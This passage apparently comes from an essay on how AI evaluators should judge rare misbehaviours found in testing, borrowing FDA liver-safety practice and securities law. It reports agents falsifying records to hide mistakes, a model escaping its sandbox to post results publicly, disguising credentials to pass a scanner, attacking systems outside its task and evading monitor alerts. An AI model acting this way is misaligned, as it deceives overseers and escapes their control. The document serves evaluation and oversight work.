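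None of the counts in the first four rows would pass an ordinary significance test. Two cases against none in a control group of the same size give a p-value of 0.5. The FDA could still take them seriously because it knew what such cases had meant for earlier drugs and how the injury develops, and because milder injuries were more common in patients taking the drug. In the longer bromfenac trials, 2.8% of patients on the drug had liver enzyme levels above three times the upper limit of normal, compared with none on placebo.

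Two cases don't give a precise rate. For dilevalol, 2 in 1,000 gives an exact interval from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Dividing by ten puts the rate of severe injury between 1 in 41,000 and 1 in 1,400. For a blood pressure drug with many alternatives, even the lower rate might be unacceptable. The prediction for bromfenac was 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, and later estimates put its rate of liver failure at about 1 in 10,000.

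In 2009, FDA said it knew of no drug that had produced Hy's law cases and then proved safe for the liver in a larger population. That record is impressive, but applying the rule prevents some false alarms from being discovered. Tasosartan was never given to a large population after its one case, so nobody can know whether that case was misleading. Bromfenac and troglitazone are better evidence because FDA approved them despite their Hy's law cases, and the predicted injuries followed.

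A warning may not reduce the risk much. The FDA approved bromfenac only for short-term use, with a recommended maximum of 10 days. Doctors prescribed it for longer, and all the severe injuries were in patients who took it for more than 10 days. Four letters urged doctors to test the livers of patients on troglitazone every month, but they had little effect. Monthly testing would have given only partial protection anyway, because in 19 of 94 reported cases of liver failure, the patient went from normal test results to irreversible injury in less than a month.

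### Deciding whether the drug caused a case

With only one or two cases, a mistake about their cause can change the conclusion. Senior, a liver safety specialist at FDA, notes that neither blood tests nor a biopsy can establish that a drug caused a liver injury, so doctors also need the patient's history. They look at the timing of the injury, what happens if the patient stops or restarts the drug, and other possible causes.

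Timing can rule a drug out if the injury began before the patient took it, but otherwise timing seldom settles whether the drug was the cause. Most drug-related liver injuries begin at least a few weeks after the first dose. With troglitazone, the delay ranged from three days to more than two years.

Doctors have more reason to suspect a drug if the patient recovers after stopping it, but this evidence is not conclusive. Liver injuries caused by a drug can get worse for days or weeks after the last dose. Patients can also recover while still taking a harmful drug, because the liver often adapts. Almost all ximelagatran patients with raised liver enzymes improved whether or not they stopped taking it, though those who stopped improved faster.

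If the injury returns when the patient takes the drug again, that is usually strong evidence that the drug caused it. But a second exposure can cause a sudden and more severe reaction, as happened with the anesthetic halothane. FDA advises against restarting the drug for most patients whose enzymes rose above five times the upper limit of normal. Tolerating a second exposure doesn't rule out the drug as the cause, again because of adaptation. Of 18 patients who restarted ximelagatran after recovering, only 2 had another enzyme rise.

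Doctors then have to exclude other explanations one by one. The FDA's list includes hepatitis viruses, alcohol, gallstones, heart failure and other medicines. Patients may not mention herbal products or over-the-counter painkillers unless someone asks. In the ximelagatran trials, 37 patients given the drug had raised enzymes and bilirubin together, but only 13 of them clearly had no other explanation. Five patients in the comparison group had the same combination.

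FDA wants companies to report a possible Hy's law case promptly, before excluding other causes, and then follow the patient until the injury resolves. Reporting a case therefore requires much less evidence than rejecting the drug. The US Supreme Court made a related point in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), holding that reports of harm can matter to investors without being statistically significant.

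### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI evaluator has better data than a drug regulator in several respects. The evaluator knows that the 4 confirmed cases came from 10,000 runs and can calculate a rate directly instead of inferring one from the share of complaints that mention falsified records. But after release, outsiders who compare public reports of AI incidents usually don't know how often people used each model, and a widely publicized failure may prompt more reports of the same kind. Ranking models based on these reports would have the same weaknesses as ranking drugs by PRR.

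Cause is also easier to establish for an AI agent than for a drug. A transcript shows the agent editing the log, whereas a doctor can only infer what happened inside a patient's liver. The evaluator still has to consider innocent explanations, but can test them by replaying the scenario hundreds of times without hurting anyone. Each replay can start from the same point, so the agent doesn't build up tolerance as a patient might, although it may recognize the test.

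The evaluator's main disadvantage is having nothing like Hy's law. FDA can treat two cases as decisive because it knows from many patients and several drugs roughly how often such injuries become fatal. Nobody has shown that an agent that falsifies a payment log in testing will do something much worse in use, or how often. OpenAI has compared the rates it forecast before release with the real rates after release, but only for the same behaviors. To validate a warning behavior, developers would need to record it in many models and then find out which of those models caused serious harm.

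Estimating how often a warning behavior leads to a serious incident would take a lot of data. If 30 confirmed cases of the behavior had led to 3 serious incidents, the exact interval for that share would run from 2% to 27%. The share might also change from one model to the next, because developers change how they train their models, whereas human livers work in much the same way whichever drug a patient takes. Developers could even train a model to stop showing the warning behavior without removing whatever made it dangerous. The next evaluator would then see no warning behavior, even though the model was still dangerous.

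The reasoning behind designated medical events applies to AI more easily, because it doesn't depend on a known ratio between mild and severe harm. A falsified record is already harmful, and a transcript can show that the agent was responsible. A developer can therefore decide in advance to investigate after one confirmed case of certain behaviors, without knowing what else the model will do.

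## Choosing a decision rule

A decision rule specifies what to do for each possible test result. The evaluator with 4 confirmed cases needs one before going further, because some reasonable rules would approve the new model on those results and others would block it.

### The candidate rules

The simplest rule is to act on any confirmed case. One falsified record shows that the agent can falsify records, and an agent that handles millions of tasks a day will have many chances to do it again. But under this rule the outcome depends on the number of test runs, so a developer could improve its chances of passing by testing less. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 1% chance of finding a case, while a test of a million runs is almost certain to find one.

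Another rule is to act only when the new model is significantly worse than the previous one. This limits false alarms and doesn't require agreement on an acceptable rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this reasoning for one decline, in how safely the model handled hateful requests that included images, and calls it "not statistically significant". For rare behaviors, though, the rule misses most real increases. It also makes a model more likely to pass when the test is small, and it passes any model that is no worse than its predecessor, even if the predecessor was unacceptable.

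A third possibility is to require the upper confidence limit on the model's rate to be below a tolerable rate. The estimated rate alone isn't enough, because it is zero for any clean test, whether of ten runs or 10 million. The upper limit is high when the test is small, so a small test fails even if it is clean. But somebody has to choose the tolerable rate, and if they choose one too low for the size of the test, every model fails. With 10,000 runs, no model could meet a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000, because even a clean result has an upper limit of 3 in 10,000.

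*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) gives a small worked example of the upper-limit rule. Zhu and Chang tested how often a method for finding faults in the components of a simulated decision-making system would report a fault in a healthy component. Before the test, they set a maximum rate of 20%. The method made no false reports in 20 components, so the upper limit was 13.9% and the method passed. One false report would have raised the limit to 21.6%, and the method would have failed. Zhu and Chang claim only that the rate of false reports is below 20%, not that it is zero.

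The evaluator could also require a difference to be both significant and large, as drug regulators do when they screen reports. This is a good way to ignore small changes in common behaviors, such as stray symbols in headings. It doesn't help with rare behaviors, because a rise from such low counts has to be large to be significant. When the previous model has fewer than about 15 cases, any significant rise is at least a doubling, so also requiring the rate to double would never change the result.

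The next table shows how often four of these rules would lead to action after 10,000 independent runs.

| Rule | Cases needed | True rate 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed case | 1 | 10% | 63% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Estimate above 2 in 10,000 | 3 | About 0% | 8% | 76% | Over 99% |
| Upper limit above 1 in 1,000 | 5 | About 0% | 0.4% | 37% | 97% |
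| Significant rise from zero cases | 6 | About 0% | 0.1% | 21% | 93% |

If a rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and 4 in 10,000 is not, none of the four rules separates the two well. Acting on even one case would hold back 63% of acceptable models, while waiting for significance would let through 79% of unacceptable ones. Acting on three cases is the best compromise, but it still misses about a quarter of the unacceptable models. Reducing both kinds of error would require a larger test.

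The table also overstates how often a test with repeated scenarios finds a case. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, cases cluster together, so more tests find none. The any-case rule would then be triggered 42% of the time at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, and 89% of the time at 4 in 10,000.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

None of these rules takes account of what the errors cost. An expected-loss rule does. Let P be the probability that the model has an unacceptable problem, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better on average when

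P × M > (1 − P) × F

which means that P must be greater than 1/(1 + M/F). If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, so the developer should act once the problem is more than about 2% likely.

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces this rule to C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on when an automatic system should decline to decide. It concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity and should change with the stakes. The usual 5% significance threshold stays the same whatever the stakes.

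To use the rule, the evaluator needs a probability. Suppose that the model's true rate is either an acceptable 1 in 10,000 or an unacceptable 4 in 10,000, and that before the test the evaluator thought the higher rate 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each confirmed case is four times as probable at the higher rate, so it multiplies the odds by 4. The clean runs together multiply them by about 0.05. After four cases, the odds are

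(1/9) × 4⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 1.4

or a probability of about 59%. One case would give 2.2%, just above the threshold, and no cases would give 0.6%. Since three of the four cases came from one scenario, 59% is too high. A rough correction for clustering lowers it to about 21%, which is still ten times the threshold.

Both the costs and the starting probability are guesses, so the evaluator should vary them and see whether the decision changes. The table gives the smallest number of cases in 10,000 independent runs at which the developer should act. A zero means the developer should act even if the test finds no cases.

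| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if the problem is more likely than | 1% likely before the test | 10% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 6 cases | 4 | 3 |
| 10 times | 9% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 times | 2% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four cases are enough in eleven of the twelve combinations. They are not enough for someone who initially thought the problem very unlikely and considers a miss no worse than a false alarm. One case would be much more contentious, because the answer would depend on which guesses people accepted. They would then do better to collect more data than to argue about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

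The other rules also depend on these guesses. A developer that waits for six cases is acting as though a miss would do little harm or the problem were very unlikely, whether or not anyone has said so. The expected-loss rule makes those assumptions explicit. But a developer under pressure to release can choose numbers that give the answer it wants, which is a good reason to settle them before the test.

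### When a miss could be catastrophic

If missing a dangerous behavior might kill many people, a miss could be enormously worse than a delay, and the threshold for stopping would be tiny. By this argument, a developer should stop for anything, perhaps even for a test that found no dangerous behavior but was slightly too small.

The number of clean runs required before release grows only with the logarithm of the cost ratio, because each clean run lowers the odds by the same proportion. In the example with two possible rates, a cost ratio of 50 requires about 5,700 clean runs, and a ratio of a billion requires about 62,000.

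Rarity increases the required number of runs much faster. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers a model equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate. The regulator needs 915 harm-free runs if the higher rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that when harms are too rare to test at a feasible scale, developers should stop enlarging the tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

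Extreme stakes cause trouble for the expected-loss rule when the test may be misleading. Suppose a model with the problem has a 1% chance of recognizing the test and behaving perfectly during it. If the starting probability that the model has the problem is 10%, no number of clean runs can lower it below about 0.1%. If a miss is also more than about 900 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule blocks every model, whatever the results.

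A rule that blocks every model cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, but the argument for it has some merit. If no test result could justify a release, the decision should not be based on test results. The developer needs protections that would work even if the model had fooled the evaluator, such as limited permissions and monitoring that can stop the agent partway through a task.

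The developer should also account for the harm of delaying the new model, since customers would keep using the old one, which falsified a record too. Only behaviors with a plausible route to catastrophe should be weighted as catastrophic. A false entry in a payment log can ruin a company's accounts, but multiplying its estimated harm by a billion because AI in general might be dangerous would make it impossible to rank findings.

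Some developers already act on possibilities they can't rule out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that they had. Crossing a threshold leads to stronger safeguards, a more proportionate response to a remote possibility than abandoning the model.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle rare cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets performance levels before testing. A model that reaches one may have entered a higher risk tier, and OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, describe abilities in words, such as reliably evading detection, and set no maximum rate for misaligned actions. The framework forbids deploying a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An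 internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation.

These thresholds concern a model's capabilities, but a falsified record is mainly evidence of its tendencies, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is more useful for judging those. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a monitor grade any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Grade 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

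Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 and Sol received 73, and neither received any at grade 4. If the two models were equally prone to such behavior, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0002, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But comparing the models doesn't show whether Astra's rate of about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks is acceptable. OpenAI describes the prevalence as very low. It also required Astra to go through "blocking" alignment evaluations before wide internal use, but it doesn't give a pass mark in its description of them.

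One result in the system card closely resembles the invented example. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, Sol. This is about a 200-fold improvement, but Astra still clearly fails a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000, since the upper limit on its rate is about 2.5 in 1,000. Apollo also found that Astra often mentioned being evaluated, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

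Anthropic also tends to express its conclusions in words and by comparison with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged very low. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior, although it was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have finished a task. In a risk report on another model, Anthropic mentioned rare cases of active concealment by earlier versions and judged the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. These judgments may well be right, but readers can't tell how many more cases would have changed them.

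OpenAI comes closest to a fixed rule in its monitoring of models during training and testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule sets no threshold for the rate of alerts, so one is enough, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue.

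That seems right for a pause, which staff can quickly reverse. But the rule works only if the monitor gives the alert its highest priority. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes avoided a highest-priority alert.

OpenAI has also acted on a few incidents without estimating a rate. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model's instructions were to post some results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted them publicly on GitHub. In another run, it split up and disguised an access credential to get past a security scanner. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and safeguards, and later restored limited access.

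### A rule with three tiers

A falsified record and a stray symbol need different decision rules, so the evaluator can sort behaviors into tiers. One tier is for sentinel behaviors, where a single confirmed case triggers an investigation. A behavior in this tier should be both serious and hard to explain innocently, even from a single case. The second criterion is also part of the reasoning behind drug regulators' list of designated medical events.

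Falsifying a record to hide a mistake and disabling a monitoring system without permission meet both conditions. Deleting the wrong file can do as much damage, but it is often an ordinary error, and one case reveals little about the model. The evaluator can treat it as a serious behavior and compare the upper limit on its rate with a tolerable rate. Minor behaviors, such as formatting faults, need a rise that is both statistically significant and larger than a set size.

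| Tier | Investigate or test further if | Delay or restrict the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | There is one confirmed case | The upper limit is still above a strict tolerable rate after the investigation |
| Serious | The upper limit is above the tolerable rate | It is still above that rate after a planned second round of tests |
| Minor | The rise is significant and larger than the set size | Normally never |

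The threshold for investigating is lower than the threshold for delaying because an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than an unnecessary delay. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a delay, and a delay is 100 times as bad as an investigation, the developer should investigate when the problem is more than about 0.02% likely. That assumes the investigation would find the problem, but if it would succeed only half the time, the threshold rises only to 0.04%, which hardly matters. By this arithmetic, more testing can be worthwhile even after a clean result, although after a confirmed case investigators also have a transcript to work from.

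US discrimination law separates the two stages similarly, as in *Jones v. City of Boston*. In AI testing, separating them removes much of the disagreement about small counts, because someone who thinks 4 cases prove nothing about the overall rate can still agree to replay the payment scenario.

Withdrawing a model already in use should usually require more evidence than delaying a new one, because customers may depend on it. Before withdrawing a model, the developer could require that the estimated rate in fresh runs, not just its upper limit, be above the tolerable rate, and restrict the dangerous permission in the meantime. If the harm is severe and still happening, the developer shouldn't wait for the fresh runs.

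### Applying the rule to the falsified records

The first confirmed case triggers an investigation of the new model. The previous model's single case would have triggered one too, so the rule doesn't require deciding whether the new model is worse.

Suppose the evaluator replays the payment scenario 200 more times and confirms 18 falsified records, or 9%, with an interval from about 5% to 14%. The rate is lower than the original 15%, as expected, but the problem is real. The evaluator then gives the agent a button for reporting its own errors, and the agent falsifies no records in another 200 runs.

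Whether this is good enough depends on the tolerable rate, which the evaluator can work out from real use. If the agent will handle about 100 duplicate payments a day, or 700 a week, and the company can tolerate at most one falsified record a week, the tolerable rate is 1 in 700 duplicate payments. A clean result in 200 runs has an upper limit of about 1 in 67, which is about ten times the tolerable rate. Showing that the button works well enough would take about 2,100 clean runs.

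That covers only one scenario. Suppose the developer has also set a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000 across the whole range of tempting situations. The model fails this part of the rule because its four cases are still consistent with a rate that high after the evaluator allows for clustering.

The developer can add the button everywhere and test again on new scenarios. The new test could use about 4,750 independent runs and pass the model if there is at most one case. If the true rate has fallen to 1 in 10,000, the model would pass about 92% of the time. Running about 1,300 new scenarios five times each would provide roughly as much information as those 4,750 independent runs.

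Until both tests are complete, the developer could release the agent without permission to edit payment logs. This restriction prevents the harm and leaves customers with most of the product. It also changes the expected-loss calculation, because a false alarm now leads to a missing feature instead of a delayed release.

### Fixing the rule before the test

The developer should choose the tiers, tolerable rates and sample sizes before anyone sees a transcript. Kaur recommends publicly registering the kinds of harm, the rates a test should detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. The developer has to set the tolerable rate before the sample size, since the rate determines how many runs the evaluator needs. A developer that starts with the number of runs its budget allows may choose whatever tolerable rate those runs can test.

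The commitment should also name the person who can delay the release and state what happens if the result is unclear. Otherwise, the developer could respond to an unclear result by ordering more tests and releasing the model before they finish.

Zhu and Chang gave each question its own verdict and did not combine the verdicts into a single pass or fail, so a good result on one measure couldn't compensate for a bad result on another. An evaluator should do the same with sentinel behaviors. If the new model flatters users less but falsifies more records, an average score might improve despite the increase in falsification.

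A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong because nobody can foresee every behavior. The developer should be free to become stricter when something unexpected appears. If it wants to become more lenient after seeing the results, it should publish both the original rule and the reason for departing from it. OpenAI is moving toward a related practice for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

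### Too many alarms

If one case is enough to start an investigation, staff may soon be investigating all the time and stop taking alarms seriously. This risk grows with the number of sentinel behaviors on the list. If each behavior has a true rate of 1 in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs would trigger an average of about two investigations per model for a list of 20 behaviors, and about 19 for a list of 200. The list should therefore be short, and only cases that human reviewers have confirmed should count.

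OpenAI had this problem with the safeguards for its long-running model. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. It reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but a few weeks of limited use can't rule out rare failures. A developer that tunes its alarms should retest them on the known incidents after each change, to check that it is removing only false alarms.

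### Changing what counts

A developer that dislikes the result can change what counts as a case. If someone decides after the test that the payment scenario's instructions were ambiguous, three of the four cases no longer count, and the upper limit for independent runs falls from 9.2 to 4.7 in 10,000.

The instructions may have been ambiguous, so a ban on all exclusions would be too strict. The evaluator can instead write down the grounds for exclusion in advance and apply them to whole scenarios, whether or not the agent misbehaved. Excluding the payment scenario then removes all 20 of its runs for both models, not just the three bad ones. The evaluator should report the results with and without that scenario.

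Zhu and Chang did something similar with missing data. They decided in advance how much data they would need to score a component. Of 72 combinations of component and operating condition, 17 fell short, and Zhu and Chang reported these as abstentions instead of counting them as passes or dropping them without comment. A run in which the logging tool crashed before the agent could edit anything belongs in the same category, because it isn't evidence of either honesty or dishonesty.

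### Stopping early

A sentinel case justifies starting an investigation immediately, but the evaluator should still complete the planned test. If testing stops when the first case appears at run 500, the estimated rate is 20 in 10,000, which is probably much too high. Testing until the result looks good enough creates the opposite problem.

Sequential methods such as Wald's let evaluators stop a test early if everyone agrees on the stopping rule beforehand. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) uses confidence limits that hold simultaneously, so the decisions reached by the time the test stops remain valid together. Its stopping rule also ignores remaining uncertainty about groups already shown to be below the threshold. An evaluator could similarly stop testing scenarios that have clearly passed and use the remaining runs on those still in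 doubt. Ordinary confidence intervals wouldn't be valid for a test run this way.

### Training away the test instead of the cause

The hardest problem comes after the investigation, when the developer could train the model on the payment scenario until it stops falsifying records there. The next test would look clean, but the model might still falsify time sheets.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raised a similar concern about OpenAI's long-running model. He welcomed the pause and the new safeguards, but argued that making incidents rarer does not fix the basic fault if a model will still get around its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task.

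OpenAI has some evidence that fixes can improve behavior beyond the incidents that prompted them. It reports that improving on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behavior in actual use. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test in which a model working on a nearly impossible hacking problem could cheat by attacking a neighboring system. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had penalized cheating in Astra's training but had not built training exercises around this scenario.

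This zero is better evidence than a zero on a scenario used in training. But the test contained only two planted systems, and OpenAI acknowledges that it provides limited evidence about other tasks. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra did attack systems outside its assignment, in 60 of 499 runs at first and in 2 of 500 after the researchers changed the instructions to forbid internet access more explicitly.

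Fixing the cause of misbehavior means changing the training that produced it. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misaligned behavior, but warns that this gets harder as models advance. A developer that finds falsified records should look for training tasks that rewarded agents for reports that only looked correct.

The evaluator can check whether the fix works by withholding some scenarios from the developer. The developer studies the payment scenario, and the evaluator keeps related ones about refunds, deliveries and time sheets out of training. If falsification stops in the payment scenario but continues in the others, the developer has not removed the cause, and the agent should not regain permission to edit logs.

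## Reporting a rare finding

Outsiders usually can't rerun an evaluator's tests, so they have to judge a finding from what the evaluator or developer publishes. A report that gives only "4 cases in 10,000 runs" leaves out most of what they need. The next table lists what a report should contain. It assumes that the evaluator also checked the grader by giving it 50 transcripts with planted falsifications and by having people read 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts.

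| What to report | In the example | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and confirmed cases | 14 flagged, 4 confirmed | Whether people checked the grader's flags |
| Runs, distinct scenarios and cases in each | 10,000 runs of 500 scenarios; 3 cases in one scenario, 1 in another | How much independent evidence there is |
| Source of the scenarios | The evaluator wrote them to tempt the agent | Whether the rate applies to ordinary use |
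| The grader's errors | It caught 40 of 50 planted cases; people found none in 1,000 unflagged transcripts | How many cases the grader may have missed |
| The interval | About 1 to 10 per 10,000, if runs are independent | How far off the estimate could be |
| Replays | 18 cases in 200 more runs of the payment scenario; none in 200 with a button for reporting errors | Whether the behavior recurs, and what affects it |
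| Transcripts | All 4, or a reason for withholding them | Whether they would call it falsification |

With only four cases, a reader can check every one. But the evaluator may have good reasons to withhold a transcript. It may contain private data or a working attack method, and a published scenario can end up in the next model's training data, which spoils it as a test. In such cases, the evaluator can remove the sensitive parts, or have an independent reviewer read the full transcripts and publish a verdict.

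### Three accounts of the same four cases

A fair summary of the example could be quite short:

> In 10,000 test runs, the new model falsified a record to hide its own mistake at least 4 times. An automated grader flagged 14 transcripts, and reviewers confirmed 4. The grader caught 40 of 50 planted cases, so it may have missed some real ones. The confirmed rate is 4 per 10,000 (95% interval 1 to 10, or wider after allowing for repeated scenarios). This is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the evaluator wrote the 500 test scenarios to tempt the model. Three cases came from one scenario, about a duplicate payment. In 200 more runs of that scenario, the model falsified the record 18 times, but it never did so in 200 runs with a button for reporting errors. The previous model had 1 case on the same tests, but these counts are too small to show whether the new model is worse. The four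 transcripts are in the appendix.

A critic could use the same results to write something much more frightening:

> The new model falsifies company records to cover up its mistakes, and testers caught it four times as often as the model it replaces. In one payment task, it did so 15% of the time. At 10 million tasks a day, that means 4,000 falsified records.

A developer could make them sound like good news:

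> The new model kept honest records in 99.96% of test runs. Most transcripts flagged for review were false alarms, and the difference from the previous model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

Both misleading versions use correct arithmetic. But the critic's 15% comes from the 20 runs that first drew attention to the payment scenario, and the replays gave 9%. The figure of 4,000 a day assumes that every real task is as likely to trigger the behavior as the tests are, and the fourfold rise is based on five cases.

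The developer's version leaves out the agent's falsification. It also presents the lack of a significant difference as reassuring, although the test had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a fourfold rise. Each of its statements is defensible on its own, so it is harder to challenge than the critic's version.

### Matrixx and the "total mix"

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx, which sold Zicam Cold Remedy, argued that reports of harm were too few to matter. Zicam made up about 70% of its sales. As the law firm WilmerHale recounts, the company had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It publicly denied any link and raised its revenue growth forecast to between 50% and 80%. Then the television program *Good Morning America* reported on a study linking Zicam to loss of smell, and the share price fell from $13.40 to $9.94 in a day.

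Shareholders sued for securities fraud. To win, they had to show that Matrixx had misled them about something material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable investor's view. Matrixx argued that the reports couldn't be material without a statistically significant link between the drug and the loss of smell. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case, but an appeals court reversed that decision.

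The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the shareholders. It applied its existing test, under which an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Requiring statistical significance would exclude information that investors reasonably care about, and statistically significant data aren't always available. The ruling let the lawsuit continue but didn't establish that Zicam causes loss of smell.

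The court also refused to treat every report as material. People who take a cold remedy will sometimes fall ill for other reasons, so reports alone aren't enough. The "something more" that is needed can come from the reports' source, content and context. In this case, according to the National Law Review, medical experts and researchers had given Matrixx information that plausibly indicated a reliable causal link.

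This standard is vague, which was the First Circuit's objection to practical significance in *Jones*. A company can't calculate in advance whether a set of reports will count. But a fixed threshold is easy to exploit, as a lawyer for investors pointed out after the ruling. It would be even easier to exploit in AI testing, where the developer chooses how many runs to do. A developer that stopped at 1,000 runs per model would almost never get a significant result for a behavior this rare, and without one, the rule Matrixx proposed wouldn't require it to tell investors about the behavior.

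The ruling covers only what companies tell investors, so it gives users and the public no right to see an AI developer's test results. A company can also stay silent unless it has a separate duty to speak. But if a developer tells investors that its agents keep accurate accounts while it holds four confirmed transcripts of falsified records, it can't defend the omission simply by pointing to a p-value of 0.38. The omission would matter more if bookkeeping agents brought in most of the developer's revenue, as Zicam did for Matrixx, and still more after the replays had produced 18 further cases.

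### Rare behaviors in system cards and incident reports

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports counts from which readers can calculate confidence intervals. A monitor raised 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed staff tasks, which gives an exact confidence interval of 4.3 to 8.8 per 10,000. Because the tasks were real work, this rate is more relevant to ordinary use than one from scenarios written to elicit misbehavior. The monitor raised no flags at the most severe grade, so the rate of such behavior is below about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor misses nothing.

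A flag from an automated monitor may be a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless tasks, false alarms would account for about 27 of the 34 flags. To interpret the count, readers need the monitor's error rate or the number of flags that human reviewers upheld.

The card's other relevant result is Apollo Research's count of 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, which has an interval of about 10 to 27 per 10,000. The interval is narrow, but the runs seem to have repeated a single simulated research task, so they are good evidence about that task and only weak evidence about falsification elsewhere. Readers need such a count to come with information like Apollo's warning that the model often mentioned being evaluated.

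Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is harder to use on this point. It reports that earlier versions broke rules and hid it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. On its own, this upper limit doesn't show how much evidence there is, since it could describe 9 cases in a million interactions or 900 in 100 million. With 9 cases, the top of the confidence interval is about four times the bottom, while with 900 it is about 14% higher. The percentage also doesn't show whether the cases came from many kinds of task or from one.

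Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives more detail about actual incidents, including the size of both searches for break-ins. It also discloses that the same outside partner built all four evaluations and that the models ran without the cyber safeguards of released models.

Readers still have to choose the right denominator. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access. The July review found six break-ins in 141,006 cybersecurity runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and the rate would be at least that high among the runs that really had internet access. A developer could truthfully quote 1 in 120 million, but that would make the behavior look thousands of times rarer than it was in the tests where it could happen.

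In its later account of the UK AISI tests, Anthropic gives the conditions along with the count. Mythos 5 had 9 bad runs out of 43, which gives an interval of about 10% to 36%. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. These details let a reader see that the rate is alarming for such tests but doesn't predict the rate for ordinary customers.

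### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer's overall safety conclusion is harder to check than a count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other risks, catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely.

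Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

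That doubt about detection is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the methods would have given much the same result for a dangerous model. A conclusion that depends on models' limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve. Anthropic partly concedes the point, listing as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, or may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

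Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that it had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but readers of the public version could not know that they pointed toward greater risk. A developer that withholds cases should therefore publish an independent reviewer's opinion on whether they strengthen or weaken its conclusion.

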